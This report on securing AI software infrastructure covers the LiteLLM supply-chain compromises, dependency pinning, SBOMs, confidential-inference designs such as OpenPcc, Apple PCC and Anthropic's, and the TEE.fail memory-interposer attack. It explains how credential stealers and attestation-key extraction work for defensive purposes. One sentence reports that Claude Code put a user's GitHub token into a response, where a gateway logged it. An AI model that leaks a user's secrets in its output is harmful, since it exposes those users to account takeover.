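After the attack, LiteLLM rebuilt its release pipeline with separate steps and adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which replace a stored upload token with one that expires quickly. Attackers compromised LiteLLM again on 21 October 2026.

They published version 1.107.0, which also stole credentials. It was on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), and in LiteLLM's official container images for 2 hours and 34 minutes. Those images had been safe in March because their builders had pinned each dependency's version.

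The attackers used one LiteLLM engineer's GitHub account to change the pipeline and start the release, a second engineer's to approve it, and a third's to delete records of what the pipeline had done. Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, likewise reports that stolen GitHub tokens let the attackers submit and approve the malicious packages.

LiteLLM believes the tokens that made the malicious release possible came from the logs of its own internal gateway, which was open to the internet. The company had seen Claude Code include a user's GitHub token in a response, and a gateway that logs responses would store the token. It suspects, but has not confirmed, that the attackers entered the gateway, itself a copy of LiteLLM, through a recently patched vulnerability in the software.

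### Three comparable attacks

PyTorch's nightly builds are test versions that its developers publish daily. In December 2022, these builds depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own download site. An attacker registered the same name on PyPI. The standard installer installed that copy instead, so the attacker did not need to break into a PyTorch account.

In 2024, attackers added a cryptocurrency miner to Ultralytics, a library for recognising objects in images. They exploited a weakness in its release automation, which ran text supplied by an outsider as a command. PyPI warns maintainers about this kind of weakness, in which the title of a proposed change or the name of a branch can contain commands.

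On 17 November 2026, Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents, was hit by an attack much more like the one on LiteLLM. Two malicious releases searched for cloud credentials and ran whenever Python started. They also installed the genuine framework, so a programmer's agents kept working normally.

| Package | How the attackers got in | How long it lasted | How people found it |
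|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch nightly, 2022 | A package on PyPI with the same name as a private dependency | Five days, 25–30 December | PyTorch's team learned of the impostor package on the last day |
| Ultralytics, 2024 | Release automation that ran an outsider's text, and later a stolen PyPI token | About 13 hours for the first two releases, with two more following within days | Users noticed code that was missing from the public source, and unexpected mining |
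| Microsoft agent-framework, 2026 | Probably an account with permission to publish | 31 minutes, then about 8 minutes | Three security companies that examine new packages |

Infobae's *Una herramienta de Microsoft escondía malware capaz de robar claves de GitHub* (2026) describes the account takeover as suspected, and Microsoft had not confirmed it. The attackers uploaded another release two minutes after PyPI blocked the first, so they still had access. ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen* reports that Microsoft had closed the project's source code repository and, at the end of November, could not say when it would reopen.

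TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026) estimates about 150 downloads of the malicious versions, based on the package's average of 287 an hour. Applying that average to both periods together would give nearly 190. Both figures are far below the package's 192,534 monthly downloads, a total that reflects Microsoft's reach more than the number of people harmed.

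### Fixed versions and hashes

A programmer can pin a package, which tells the installer to accept only one exact version, or allow a range of versions. A lock file records the exact version of every package in an application, including dependencies of dependencies. PyPI recommends recording each package's hash as well.

A lock file made before 24 March would have protected an application from both malicious versions, provided nobody regenerated it during the attack. Many users seem to have had no lock file. LiteLLM is normally installed about 1,700 times a minute, and PyPI estimates that 40–50% of these installations were fetching the latest version with no version restriction.

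Hashes would have added little in this case because the attackers published new versions and left the old files alone, so a pinned version number was enough. A team that updated its lock file at 11:30 would have recorded the malicious package's hash, and every later check would have passed. The package's own list of contents included a correct hash for the malicious file. Hashes matter more when someone replaces a file without changing its version number.

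Pinning also protects an application better than it protects a library's users. A library's published requirements normally allow a range of versions so that the library can work alongside other packages. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depended directly on LiteLLM.

| What the package accepted | Packages | Could install the malware? |
|---|---|---|
| Any version | 283 | Yes |
| Any version above a minimum | 1,388 | Yes |
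| A range with an upper limit above the malicious versions | 383 | Yes |
| A range that ended below them | 74 | No |
| One safe version | 209 | No |

In total, 88% of these packages would have allowed the malware. Their developers may have had lock files for their own builds, but those did not protect people who installed the packages afresh. The count omits packages that depend on LiteLLM indirectly. It measures how many packages could have brought in the malware, and some of the 2,054 may have had no users that morning.

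### Waiting before an update

A dependency cooldown tells the installer to ignore any release younger than a chosen age. PyPI suggests three days as an example. A three-day cooldown would have prevented automatic installation of the malicious LiteLLM releases in March and October, both agent-framework releases, and the first two Ultralytics releases. It would have done less for PyTorch nightly, because the impostor package remained on PyPI for five days and people who want nightly builds are unlikely to wait.

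A cooldown works only if somebody examines the release in the meantime. If every user waited for a victim to report a problem, the delay would only postpone the attack. Detection in March depended partly on luck, since quieter malware might not have crashed the engineer's laptop. The agent-framework case is more encouraging because security companies found the malware by examining new packages, and PyPI removed the first malicious package in half an hour.

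A cooldown also delays protection against ordinary vulnerabilities. LiteLLM's October attackers may have entered through a flaw that already had a patch, and a strict three-day rule could have made that easier. To avoid this delay, Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose software updates, skip the cooldown for security fixes by default. The clinic could wait a few days before installing routine updates and let a person approve a specific release early if, according to an advisory, it fixes a serious flaw.

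### Credentials that expire, and releases that need approval

With Trusted Publishers, the project tells PyPI which repository and automated workflow may publish its packages. The workflow presents signed evidence of its identity and receives a short-lived token, so a compromised scanner has no permanent upload token to steal.

FutureSearch claims this would have prevented the March attack. That is probably true of the attack as it happened, because the criminals relied on a stored token. But a malicious scanner with access to the publishing job might have been able to request a new one. The agent-framework malware tried nearly the same thing on its victims' build systems. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) cites a caution from the security company StepSecurity that nobody has confirmed whether any of these requests succeeded.

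Separating the scanner from the publishing job is therefore as important as shortening the token's life. In October even that was not enough. LiteLLM required a second account to approve a release, but one intruder controlled both the account that could start it and the account that could approve it. If each approval required an engineer to touch a hardware key, it would be harder to fake with a token copied from a log.

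Eric Paulsen, a technology executive at the software company Coder, recommends limiting what malicious code can do after installation. He says build machines should exist for one job only, hold credentials that expire within an hour and connect only to approved addresses. The address restriction would probably have stopped the March malware from sending its results, because few organisations would have approved an address that only resembled LiteLLM's. A small clinic may find a list of approved addresses tedious to maintain, but its build machines should need relatively few.

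### Evidence of where a package came from

Build provenance is a signed statement of which source code and workflow produced a package. It serves a similar purpose to signing a model file, but also covers how the package was built. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) stresses that LiteLLM's public source code did not match the package on PyPI in March. The attackers had uploaded their two versions directly to PyPI, and neither had a corresponding release on GitHub.

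An installer that required provenance from LiteLLM's own workflow would have rejected the compromised releases. However, LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers only after the attack, so users had no established provenance to require. Rejecting every package without provenance would also have blocked LiteLLM's genuine releases.

The October attack was a harder test, because the malicious release went through the project's own pipeline. The build records for the container image listed the source as `Berri-AI/litellm` instead of the real repository, `BerriAI/litellm`. An exact comparison by a program would have detected the extra hyphen, but a person reading quickly might miss it. If the attackers had put their code in the real repository, the provenance could have been accurate even though the package was malicious.

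LiteLLM has also signed its container images since March, using one long-lived key. The signatures don't protect against a corrupted pipeline if the pipeline can use the key automatically, because it would then sign the attackers' image too.

### Finding LiteLLM in a bill of materials

Suppose the clinic's supplier rebuilt the letter-summary application at 11:30 UTC on 24 March. Its programmers had chosen an invented library, `agent-kit`, which accepts any LiteLLM version from 1.80 upwards. Nobody at the supplier had deliberately installed LiteLLM. A software bill of materials (SBOM) for that build might contain these entries, among many others:

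| Component | Version | Required by |
|---|---|---|
| `letter-app` | 5.1 | None; this is the application |
| `agent-kit` | 2.4 | `letter-app` |
| `litellm` | 1.82.8 | `agent-kit` |

When the compromise became public, the clinic could search its SBOMs for LiteLLM and find the malicious version within seconds. The "required by" column would also show the supplier which library had brought it in. If someone removed LiteLLM by hand, `agent-kit` could install it again. The FutureSearch engineer had this problem when he reopened his code editor and a plug-in brought the malicious package back.

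The search works only if the SBOM includes indirect dependencies. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires an SBOM to cover at least a product's top-level dependencies. An SBOM that listed only those would meet the minimum, but it would include `agent-kit` and omit LiteLLM.

The clinic also needs the SBOM for the right build. If the supplier rebuilt the application on 31 March with the clean version 1.83.0 and discarded the old SBOM, a search in April would find nothing wrong, even though the attackers would still have the passwords stolen on 24 March. Suppliers should keep an SBOM for every build, including builds they never delivered, because malware could have run on the build machine before the product shipped.

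Even a complete SBOM shows only whether a particular build contained LiteLLM 1.82.8. The clinic would need system records to find out whether the malware ran, network records to see whether it sent anything, and an inventory of secrets to know which ones to replace. Without those, it is safest to assume that the malware ran and took everything it could reach.

FutureSearch's case exposes a different gap, which is that a product's SBOM normally omits the tools used to develop it. The company's project used LiteLLM 1.70.4 and prohibited versions from 1.77.3 onwards, so an SBOM for it would correctly have shown no problem. The malware reached the laptop through a code editor plug-in, which installed its own copy of LiteLLM along with dozens of other packages. Similarly, an SBOM for LiteLLM would normally have omitted Trivy, because the scanner was a tool on the build machine and not part of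 the product. Organisations therefore need records of their development tools as well as of the software they deliver.

### Five months later

In August 2026 the security firm Hudson Rock obtained a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the attack. Help Net Security reports that the archive contained 433,909 files and that Hudson Rock linked 118,829 records from build machines to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce.

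CloudSEK, another security firm, counted about 2,500 exposed organisations. Both firms analysed about 434,000 stolen files, probably largely the same ones, so their totals probably don't independently confirm each other. CloudSEK said that exposure did not prove that attackers had broken into an organisation. ITPro seems to have confused files with pipelines when it reported 434,000 exposed build pipelines, since a single pipeline can produce many files.

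The files' owners were hard to identify. One set of files contained an email address from the broadcaster SiriusXM, but the names of internal servers pointed to its subsidiary AdsWizz. Other sets contained working passwords but no company name. Hudson Rock warned that organisations could have credentials in the archive without knowing it, and nobody outside could reliably tell them.

This makes an organisation's own records more valuable, but many had probably expired. GitHub keeps the logs of automated jobs for 90 days by default, so it would have deleted logs from 24 March in June unless someone had saved them. The volunteers' scripts searched those logs, so the scripts were useful in the first weeks but much less so by the time the archive appeared. An archived SBOM would still have been searchable in August.

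Replacing credentials also proved less reliable than organisations thought. TechRadar's *Massive supply chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some of the stolen keys and found that they still worked, although the organisation concerned insisted it had replaced them. This is one researcher's account and gives no failure rate. Still, the clinic should check that each old key has stopped working, not just that a new one exists.

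### Bills of materials for models and datasets

An ordinary SBOM can list LiteLLM without identifying the models it calls. The May guidance from CISA and its G7 partners covers the extra elements an SBOM needs for AI systems. Models and datasets are the obvious ones, because neither has to be distributed as a software package.

The main SBOM formats can already record this information. SPDX 3.0 has fields for a model's type, training and known limitations, and for a dataset's origin, intended use and sensitive personal data. CycloneDX has treated machine-learning models as components since version 1.5. An entry for the clinic's name-finding model could give its publisher, its version, the hash of its weights and its training datasets. Like the records in Intel's Atlas project, such entries would let the clinic trace a bad dataset to the models trained on it.

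The quality of the answer depends on what the model's publisher knows and is willing to disclose. A clinic can hash the weights itself, but it usually cannot check a statement about training data. Models that run on a provider's servers are even harder to verify, because the clinic has no file to hash and the provider may change the model without changing its name. For these models, the SBOM can record which service the application called, but it may not identify the exact model that produced a particular summary.

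There is little evidence of AI SBOM uptake. The US baseline is voluntary, and the Cyber Resilience Act's main duties do not apply until December 2027. Counting published AI SBOMs would also reveal little without checking whether they cover indirect dependencies and training data. The published accounts of the LiteLLM theft do not seem to record how many of the roughly 2,500 exposed organisations had any SBOM, or how many used one to find the package.

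## OpenPcc: running a language model where the operator cannot read the data

A bill of materials can record which hosted model a clinic's application called, but not what software the provider was running at the time or whether one of the provider's administrators read the patient's letter.

The inference engine needs the letter in readable form in the server's memory, so encryption does not close this gap. An administrator can copy that memory, and so can an intruder who steals the administrator's password. If the provider rents its machines, the cloud company's staff may also be able to copy it through the hypervisor, the program that divides a physical server into virtual machines.

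One option is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it but is extremely slow. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on private language-model inference, cites one such system, THOR, that produces about 0.2 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that rate, a 128-token summary would take more than ten minutes. The paper instead describes a prototype, also called OpenPcc, that relies on protections in commercially available chips.

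### Isolated memory and signed evidence

These chips provide a trusted execution environment (TEE), the isolated region of memory that the clinic would need if it rented a server from a provider it did not trust. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) lists three properties of a TEE. The hardware keeps even the operating system's kernel out of the protected memory. Debugging features, which could let someone pause a program and inspect it, are disabled. The hardware can also sign a statement about the running code.

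Intel's TDX, which OpenPcc uses, protects a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor cannot obtain, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data. An engine such as vLLM can run in the protected machine largely as it would in any other virtual machine.

The drawback of this convenience is that everything inside the virtual machine becomes part of the trusted computing base (TCB), the hardware, firmware and software that must all work correctly for the guarantee to hold. In OpenPcc this includes the processor, the GPU, Debian Linux, Nvidia's driver, PyTorch and vLLM. The TEE keeps the operator out, but a caller could still exploit a vulnerability in vLLM, which runs inside the TEE.

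Remote attestation gives a user signed evidence from the hardware about which software a TEE is running. As the protected machine starts, the hardware computes measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of the loaded software. The user compares them with expected values. This is similar to checking a signed model file, except that the signature comes from a chip instead of the file's publisher and covers what a particular machine has loaded.

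These tools can protect the user, the model's developer or both. The clinic can encrypt its letters so that only the TEE can read them. A developer can encrypt its model's weights and let only the TEE obtain the key, so that the model can run on somebody else's server without being given away. OpenPcc protects the user's prompts and answers. Its tests used Llama-3 8B, whose weights Meta distributes, so there were no secret weights to protect.

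### Joining the processor to the GPU

TDX protects the processor's memory, but the model does most of its arithmetic on a GPU, a separate device connected by the PCIe bus. OpenPcc extends the protection to an Nvidia H100 GPU, which has its own confidential-computing mode.

The operator switches the H100 into this mode and assigns it to the protected virtual machine. The virtual machine and the GPU then use the SPDM standard to set up an encrypted session. The letter is readable inside the virtual machine, encrypted while it crosses the PCIe bus, and readable again inside the GPU. The GPU blocks other devices from reading its memory directly.

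The processor and the GPU each produce attestation evidence. OpenPcc sends both sets to one verifier, which returns a single signed token for both. If the client checked only the processor, a dishonest provider could pass the check with a genuine TDX machine attached to a GPU that had its debugging features on.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe another arrangement for GPUs that lack a confidential mode, in which the hardware lets only the TEE use the GPU but data travels to the GPU unencrypted. They warn that this is not fully secure. The H100's encrypted session protects the data on its way to the GPU.

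OpenPcc's token describes one processor and one GPU, which is enough for Llama-3 8B. The largest models need many GPUs, and the paper leaves open how a single token should describe them all. Nvidia has a method for checking a group of its own GPUs and the switches between them, but nobody has settled how to check a group that mixes GPUs from different makers.

### One letter's path

Suppose the clinic uses a provider that runs OpenPcc. In the paper's design, a letter goes through these steps:

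1. **Measured start.** The protected virtual machine starts, and the hardware records hashes of what it loads. The machine then creates a pair of keys. It will give the public key to anyone, and it keeps the private key in protected memory until it restarts.
2. **Evidence.** The clinic's software asks for proof through a gateway, which directs traffic to the protected machines. If the gateway has no recent token, the protected machine collects signed reports from the processor and the GPU. It sends them, with its public key, to Intel Trust Authority, Intel's online verification service.
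3. **Token.** Intel's service checks the two reports and signs a token that is valid for five minutes.
4. **Client's checks.** The clinic's software checks Intel's signature, then the contents of the token. These should show that debugging is off, that the GPU started securely and that the measurements match values in a public log. Finally, it checks that the public key it received belongs to the machine in the token.
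5. **Key agreement.** The clinic's software combines its own private key with the machine's public key, and the machine does the reverse. Both arrive at the same secret without sending it.
6. **Encrypted prompt.** The clinic's software encrypts the letter with a key derived from that secret. The gateway can read the destination but not the letter.
7. **Inference.** The machine decrypts the letter, vLLM runs the model on the GPU, and the machine encrypts the summary.
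8. **Wiping and reply.** The machine erases the letter, any keys made for that request and the model's intermediate data about the letter, then sends the summary. Researchers have reconstructed prompts from such intermediate data, so erasing only the text would not be enough.

The last check in step 4 prevents a simple fraud. An attacker between the clinic and the server could pass on a genuine token but replace the machine's public key with their own. The clinic would then encrypt its letter to the attacker. To stop this, the token contains a hash that covers the key:

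hash in token = SHA-512(Intel's one-time number, followed by the machine's public key)

The clinic's software applies the same hash function to the key it received. If someone has swapped the key, the two hashes differ and the software sends nothing. The attacker cannot correct the hash without Intel's signature. A conventional certificate could also tie the key to the machine, but then the clinic would have to trust whoever issued the certificate, possibly the provider itself.

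Many confidential systems have a separate server that releases a decryption key after checking the attestation. OpenPcc does not need such a server because it protects only the conversation, and the two ends can agree on a key directly. A system that also protected stored weights would need some way to release the key that decrypts them.

Keeping one private key until the machine restarts is a weakness. Anyone who stole the key could read every encrypted request they had recorded being sent to that machine since it last started. Frequent restarts would limit how many requests a stolen key exposes.

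### What the protection costs

The researchers ran OpenPcc on a single server with an Intel Xeon processor and one H100, and compared it with two unprotected versions on the same hardware.

| Configuration | TDX and H100 protection | Gateway and server software | OpenPcc's attestation and encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM alone | Off | No | No |
| Served without protection | Off | Yes | No |
| OpenPcc | On | Yes | Yes |

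They tested 16 combinations of prompt length (32 to 1,024 tokens) and batch size (1 to 64 requests at once). The model generated 128 tokens each time. For each combination, they sent ten warm-up requests, then took the median of 50 more.

OpenPcc was slower than the unprotected served version, but a clerk waiting for a summary would not notice the difference. Its first token took 6.73% longer in the median combination, and later tokens came 3.78% more slowly. The relative delay was largest, at 28.9%, for a single 32-token prompt, where the model has very little to do. With 64 prompts of 1,024 tokens, the wait rose from 2,700 to 2,722 milliseconds, or less than 1%.

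Those percentages combine the overhead of the chips' protections with that of OpenPcc's own software, because the researchers switched on both at once. Separating the two would take a fourth configuration, with the hardware protection on but without OpenPcc's attestation and encryption, so the measurements don't support the abstract's claim to separate them. The paper says that an earlier study of the same kind of hardware found a similar overhead, which suggests that the chips account for most of it.

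Separate timings of OpenPcc's own steps point the same way. A full attestation takes about 2.03 seconds, nearly all of it in Intel's and Nvidia's tools and services. The client's three checks add 1.53 milliseconds, and encrypting a prompt takes a few millionths of a second. Because many requests share one token, the average attestation cost for each of *N* requests is roughly:

2,032 ÷ *N* + 1.53 milliseconds

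At the measured speed of 88 tokens a second, a server handling one 128-token answer at a time completes about 41 requests a minute. If the gateway fetches a new attestation token every minute, attestation adds about 51 milliseconds to each request. If it keeps each attestation token for the full five minutes, attestation adds about 11 milliseconds. The paper's claim of a few milliseconds requires about 1,000 requests per attestation token, which is realistic only for a busy server.

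The paper attributes the 28.9% delay to the attestation call on the first request. This is hard to reconcile with the method, because that call should have happened during the ten warm-up requests, and one slow request would barely change the median of 50 requests. A two-second call would also have caused a far larger delay. The encrypted transfers between the processor and the GPU are a more likely cause, but the published figures are not enough to confirm it.

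In some tests, ordinary server software slowed responses much more than the confidentiality protections did. With 64 long prompts at once, vLLM alone gave each user about 63 tokens a second. Adding the gateway and server software cut that to about 26, even with all protection off. A provider worried about speed should examine that software first.

The results may not carry over to a large commercial service. The model was small, and it ran on the same physical machine as the client and gateway, so no request crossed the internet. The longest prompts were about 750 words, shorter than some clinical letters.

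### An unfinished prototype with full marks

*OpenPcc* rates seven systems, including its own, on seven properties such as remote attestation and user anonymity. It gives its own system full marks on every property, but its section on future work says the prototype lacks three pieces needed for those marks.

The first is a relay run by another company to hide the user's internet address. Without it, the gateway can see the clinic's address, so the provider can tell when the clinic sends letters and how many, but not what they contain. The prototype also has no public log of measurements, and nobody can yet rebuild its software image and get an identical measurement. The grades therefore apply more to the design than to the tested prototype.

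The paper's list of the client's checks raises another doubt, because the only software measurement it names on the processor side is a hash of the virtual machine's firmware, which starts before the operating system. If the client checks nothing else, a provider could combine the approved firmware with a copy of vLLM that saves every letter, and the client would accept it. The paper's security analysis says that the measurements also cover the kernel and the application, so the list may be incomplete, but a buyer would need to check.

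The client also accepts processors that Intel's service reports as having out-of-date security updates. This keeps more machines usable in an experiment, but a clinic should probably require current updates.

### Two projects with almost the same name

In November 2025, about seven months before the paper, the company Confident Security launched OpenPCC, an open-source framework spelled with two capital Cs. It is also modeled on Apple's Private Cloud Compute. The company sells a managed service based on OpenPCC and said it would set up an independent foundation to look after the standard.

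The two projects appear to be unrelated. The 2026 paper does not mention Confident Security or include its framework among the systems it compares. The paper's prototype uses Python tools and Intel's verification service, while OpenPCC has a Go client and a separate server repository. Its claim to be the first open, complete system of its kind on ordinary hardware would be more convincing if the paper had discussed Confident Security's earlier framework.

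Confident Security gives more attention to anonymity. Its description of the standard, which the Cloud Security Alliance published, includes measures to prevent anyone from identifying customers by their payments or the timing of their requests. The paper's speed measurements do not cover Confident Security's version.

The example program in the company's repository accepts software that the company's automated workflows on GitHub have built and signed, so a user would be trusting the company. Like build provenance for Python packages, this check would not protect users if an intruder took over the workflow.

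### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for requests from iPhones, iPads and Macs that need a larger model than the device can run. The servers originally used only Apple's own chips. The root of trust, the component that the rest of the system has to trust, was the Secure Enclave, an Apple-designed security processor also used in iPhones.

The phone checks a server's measurements against a public log before it encrypts a request to that server. Apple cannot quietly remove entries from this log. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* promises to publish the software image behind every entry within 90 days, or sooner if an update replaces it. Researchers may therefore wait weeks to examine software that is already handling requests, but Apple cannot later hide that it ran that software.

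The design also tries to stop an attacker from targeting a particular person. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, and the phone encrypts each request so that only a few servers can decrypt it. An attacker who broke into one server would see a small share of all requests and could not easily choose whose requests those were.

According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, outsiders can download the published images, run them in a virtual machine on a Mac and test them with demonstration models. Apple also publishes the source code of certain important components, under a licence that limits its use, and pays up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws. It has commissioned an independent audit of the system that prepares servers for use.

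This openness has already exposed a serious flaw. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes CVE-2026-20685, a vulnerability in the program that sets up a PCC server as it starts. An attacker who could supply the server's configuration could write files with full system privileges and send some of the PCC server's operating data to their own server. In the published source code, a function meant to check part of the configuration was empty. The researcher found the vulnerability with Apple's research tools, and Apple paid him $150,000.

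The flaw was in software that Apple had written, signed and published, so checking that the measurement matched would not have revealed it. Publishing the code helped because someone outside Apple read it.

In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, where it runs on Intel processors with TDX and Nvidia GPUs. The OpenPcc paper had criticised PCC because it depends on Apple's hardware and because the company running the service also vouches for the machines. The extension made much of this criticism out of date. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that any component that could leak user data if compromised must have attestation from at least two independent vendors. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) says that one of the roots of trust is Google's Titan chip.

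Two vendors make it harder to fake a machine, but they do not judge whether its software is trustworthy. Apple still decides which software its devices will trust. MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) noted that the Google version was incomplete when Apple announced it on 8 June and that Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

### Anthropic's design

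Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked with the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) on a design that focuses more on protecting the model. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes the design as early research, with no commitment to offer it as a product.

Anthropic would keep most of its inference software outside the protected area, because engineers change it often. Only a small program, the loader, could decrypt the weights and the user's text and pass them to the chip that runs the model. The loader would accept instructions only if Anthropic's build system had signed them, which it should do only after several engineers have reviewed the code. The trusted computing base (TCB) would be much smaller than OpenPcc's, which includes a complete Linux system and inference engine, but the build system would become a very attractive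 target for attackers.

The root of trust would be a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that measures each stage of the server's startup. A key server would check those measurements and release the decryption keys only to an approved loader. Whoever runs the key server therefore decides what counts as trusted. Anthropic said it was exploring ways for other parties to check the code and run their own key servers, which would give users more than Anthropic's word to rely on.

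Choosing where to keep the key to the weights is hard. A cloud company's key service is convenient, but a thief with an administrator's account could change its rules to approve his own request for the key. The developer can avoid that risk by running its own key server, but must then build a secure one and connect to it over an outside network. The third option is to keep the key inside the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a RAND report on protecting weights effectively requires this for models that the most capable states might try to steal. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key server offline until someone needs to load the model.

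Anthropic's design protects users less completely than OpenPcc's. An API server would decrypt each prompt and prepare it before passing it on. Anthropic intends to decrypt customer data only where there are hardware protections, but its description leaves out how it would secure this server. The design would also rely on cloud companies to secure the hypervisor and the building, because some AI chips could not share encrypted memory with the processor at the time.

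| System | Root of trust | What outsiders can inspect | Can outsiders rebuild it and get the same measurement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPcc prototype | Intel and Nvidia | Source code | Not yet |
| PCC on Apple's servers | Apple | Every production image and some source code | No |
| PCC on Google's servers | At least two independent vendors for sensitive components | Promised images, plus open-source software for the host machine | Unclear |
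| Anthropic's design | A TPM in the server | A description of the design | No |

A clinic worried mainly about a curious administrator would be better off with any of the four than with an ordinary server, if it worked as described. If the clinic also distrusts the company that runs the service, OpenPcc's division of roles makes it the most attractive choice, although its prototype is the least ready to use.

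### Rebuilding the software behind a measurement

A measurement identifies software but does not show what it does. If a provider wrote an engine that saved every letter, published the engine's hash and ran exactly that engine, attestation would succeed. It would prove to the clinic that the provider was running the program it had announced, but it would not protect the clinic's letters.

Publishing the finished program helps, as it did with PCC, but finished programs are hard to read. Publishing the source code is better, provided that the program on the server was built from it. Suppose the attested image has a measurement beginning 7c2e, but a consultant who builds the published source for the clinic gets one beginning 91ab. She cannot tell from the hashes alone whether the difference comes from a hidden logging function or from something harmless, such as a date stored in a file or a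 slightly newer compiler.

A reproducible build removes harmless differences between builds, so the same source code and tools always produce a bit-for-bit identical file. One party builds the program and publishes it, and others build it themselves only to compare hashes. Any remaining difference is worth investigating.

Making the build reproducible is tedious because every stage has to be reproducible. A typical build compiles the code, packs it into a container with other software and turns that container into an image for the TEE. Tools such as Bazel and Nix can handle parts of this process, but according to the OpenPcc paper, nobody has yet combined them for a complete system like this at production scale. Without a reproducible build, a reviewer can use software to compare the finished program with the source, but this takes more skill and leaves more room for error.

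Rebuilding would catch some attacks like those on LiteLLM in March 2026, where the package did not match the public source. But if the build instructions call for a poisoned package, every honest builder will install it and get the same hash, so rebuilding will not expose the attack. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend putting as little outside software as possible in a protected image and vetting the tools that build it.

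A developer can publish the protected program without giving away the model, because the program only loads and runs the weights, which arrive separately in encrypted form. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against hiding any secret in the program, since somebody could extract it. A developer therefore has little reason to keep the program closed, except to avoid the work of preparing it for publication and perhaps to hide how it makes the model run fast.

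Somebody still has to read the code, which is realistic for a small loader but much less so for vLLM, where one release contained 1,456 changes. A clinic would depend on specialists to read it, and would have to choose between older software and a newer version that fewer people had examined.

### What stays closed

OpenPcc's source is open, but the internal code of Intel's processors, the firmware of Nvidia's GPUs and the chip designs remain proprietary. Intel also runs the service that checks the evidence and signs the token. A user can verify Intel's signature but cannot inspect the service to confirm that it did the checks properly.

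Apple publishes, in readable form, the firmware of its Secure Enclave and the program that starts the server, which is unusual. It does not publish its chip designs or most of its source code. On Google's servers, Apple and Google have built open-source software for the host machine, underneath the protected virtual machines, but the servers also contain closed components from Intel and Nvidia. Anthropic has published principles and a sketch, but no code.

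OpenPcc entrusts the closed parts to companies that do not run the service. This helps because a dishonest provider could not forge a token without a signing key from Intel or a weakness in the chips. But rebuilding the software would not reveal a flaw in the processor that signs the measurements, and someone with physical access to the server may be able to attack that processor directly.

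## TEE.fail: what a broken hardware guarantee does to confidential AI

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the chips that OpenPcc and similar systems rely on. The attacker must be able to open the server and control its operating system. On Intel machines, the attacker can then steal the key that signs attestation evidence and use it to make unprotected software appear protected.

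The attacker puts an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its slot, and records the data passing between the memory and the processor. Earlier work put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that they built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand equipment, and say a hobbyist could do the same. But the attack also takes skill, and some of the team had already carried out a similar one on older memory. The low price is better evidence that a company or criminal group with a few good engineers could afford the attack than that a hobbyist could carry it out.

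### Why encrypted memory still leaks

The interposer records only ciphertext, the encrypted form of the data. However, Intel's and AMD's server chips encrypt deterministically. The result depends on three things:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

If a program writes the same data to the same address twice under the same key, both writes produce the same ciphertext. Suppose a program stores a patient's test result at one address, and the interposer records 51c8 for "positive" and a07e for "negative". The attacker cannot decrypt either value but can see when the result changes. If they learn what 51c8 stands for, they can recognise every later positive result at that address.

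Secret keys can leak in the same way. To sign a message, a program may look up numbers in a small table, using a few digits of the secret key for each lookup. The attacker recovers those digits by matching the encrypted lookups to entries in the table. Chuang and colleagues obtained an Intel attestation key from a single signing operation.

Adding a value that changes with every write fixes this, because repeated data then looks different each time. Intel's SGX, an older technology that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine, did this on personal computers but supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory there. Intel dropped the changing value on servers to support up to 1 TB. A protected machine that holds Linux, PyTorch and vLLM would not fit in 512 MB, so confidential AI on these chips depends on the weaker design.

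### Which chips and which keys

The researchers tested Intel's 5th-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 processors. Intel's announcement about the research, *TEE.fail* (2025), also lists the 4th-generation Xeon and the Xeon 6. The Intel machines had the status "UpToDate" when the researchers extracted their keys, so a client that required current security updates would still have trusted them.

On AMD's chips, Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD had added a feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor, but it does not hide traffic on the memory bus. According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, the attack also extracted AMD's attestation keys. The researchers report extracting attestation keys only for Intel, whose keys pass through main memory.

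Two related attacks, also from 2025, worked on servers with the older DDR4 memory, including 3rd-generation Xeons.

| Attack | Memory | What the interposer does | Protection broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Reads encrypted traffic | Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Makes several addresses lead to one place in memory | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Reads encrypted traffic | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

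WireTap came from Georgia Tech and Purdue, and TEE.fail extends it to current servers. Battering RAM came from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. According to Intel, the Battering RAM interposer gave the researchers read and write access to SGX-protected memory.

### A genuine GPU somewhere else

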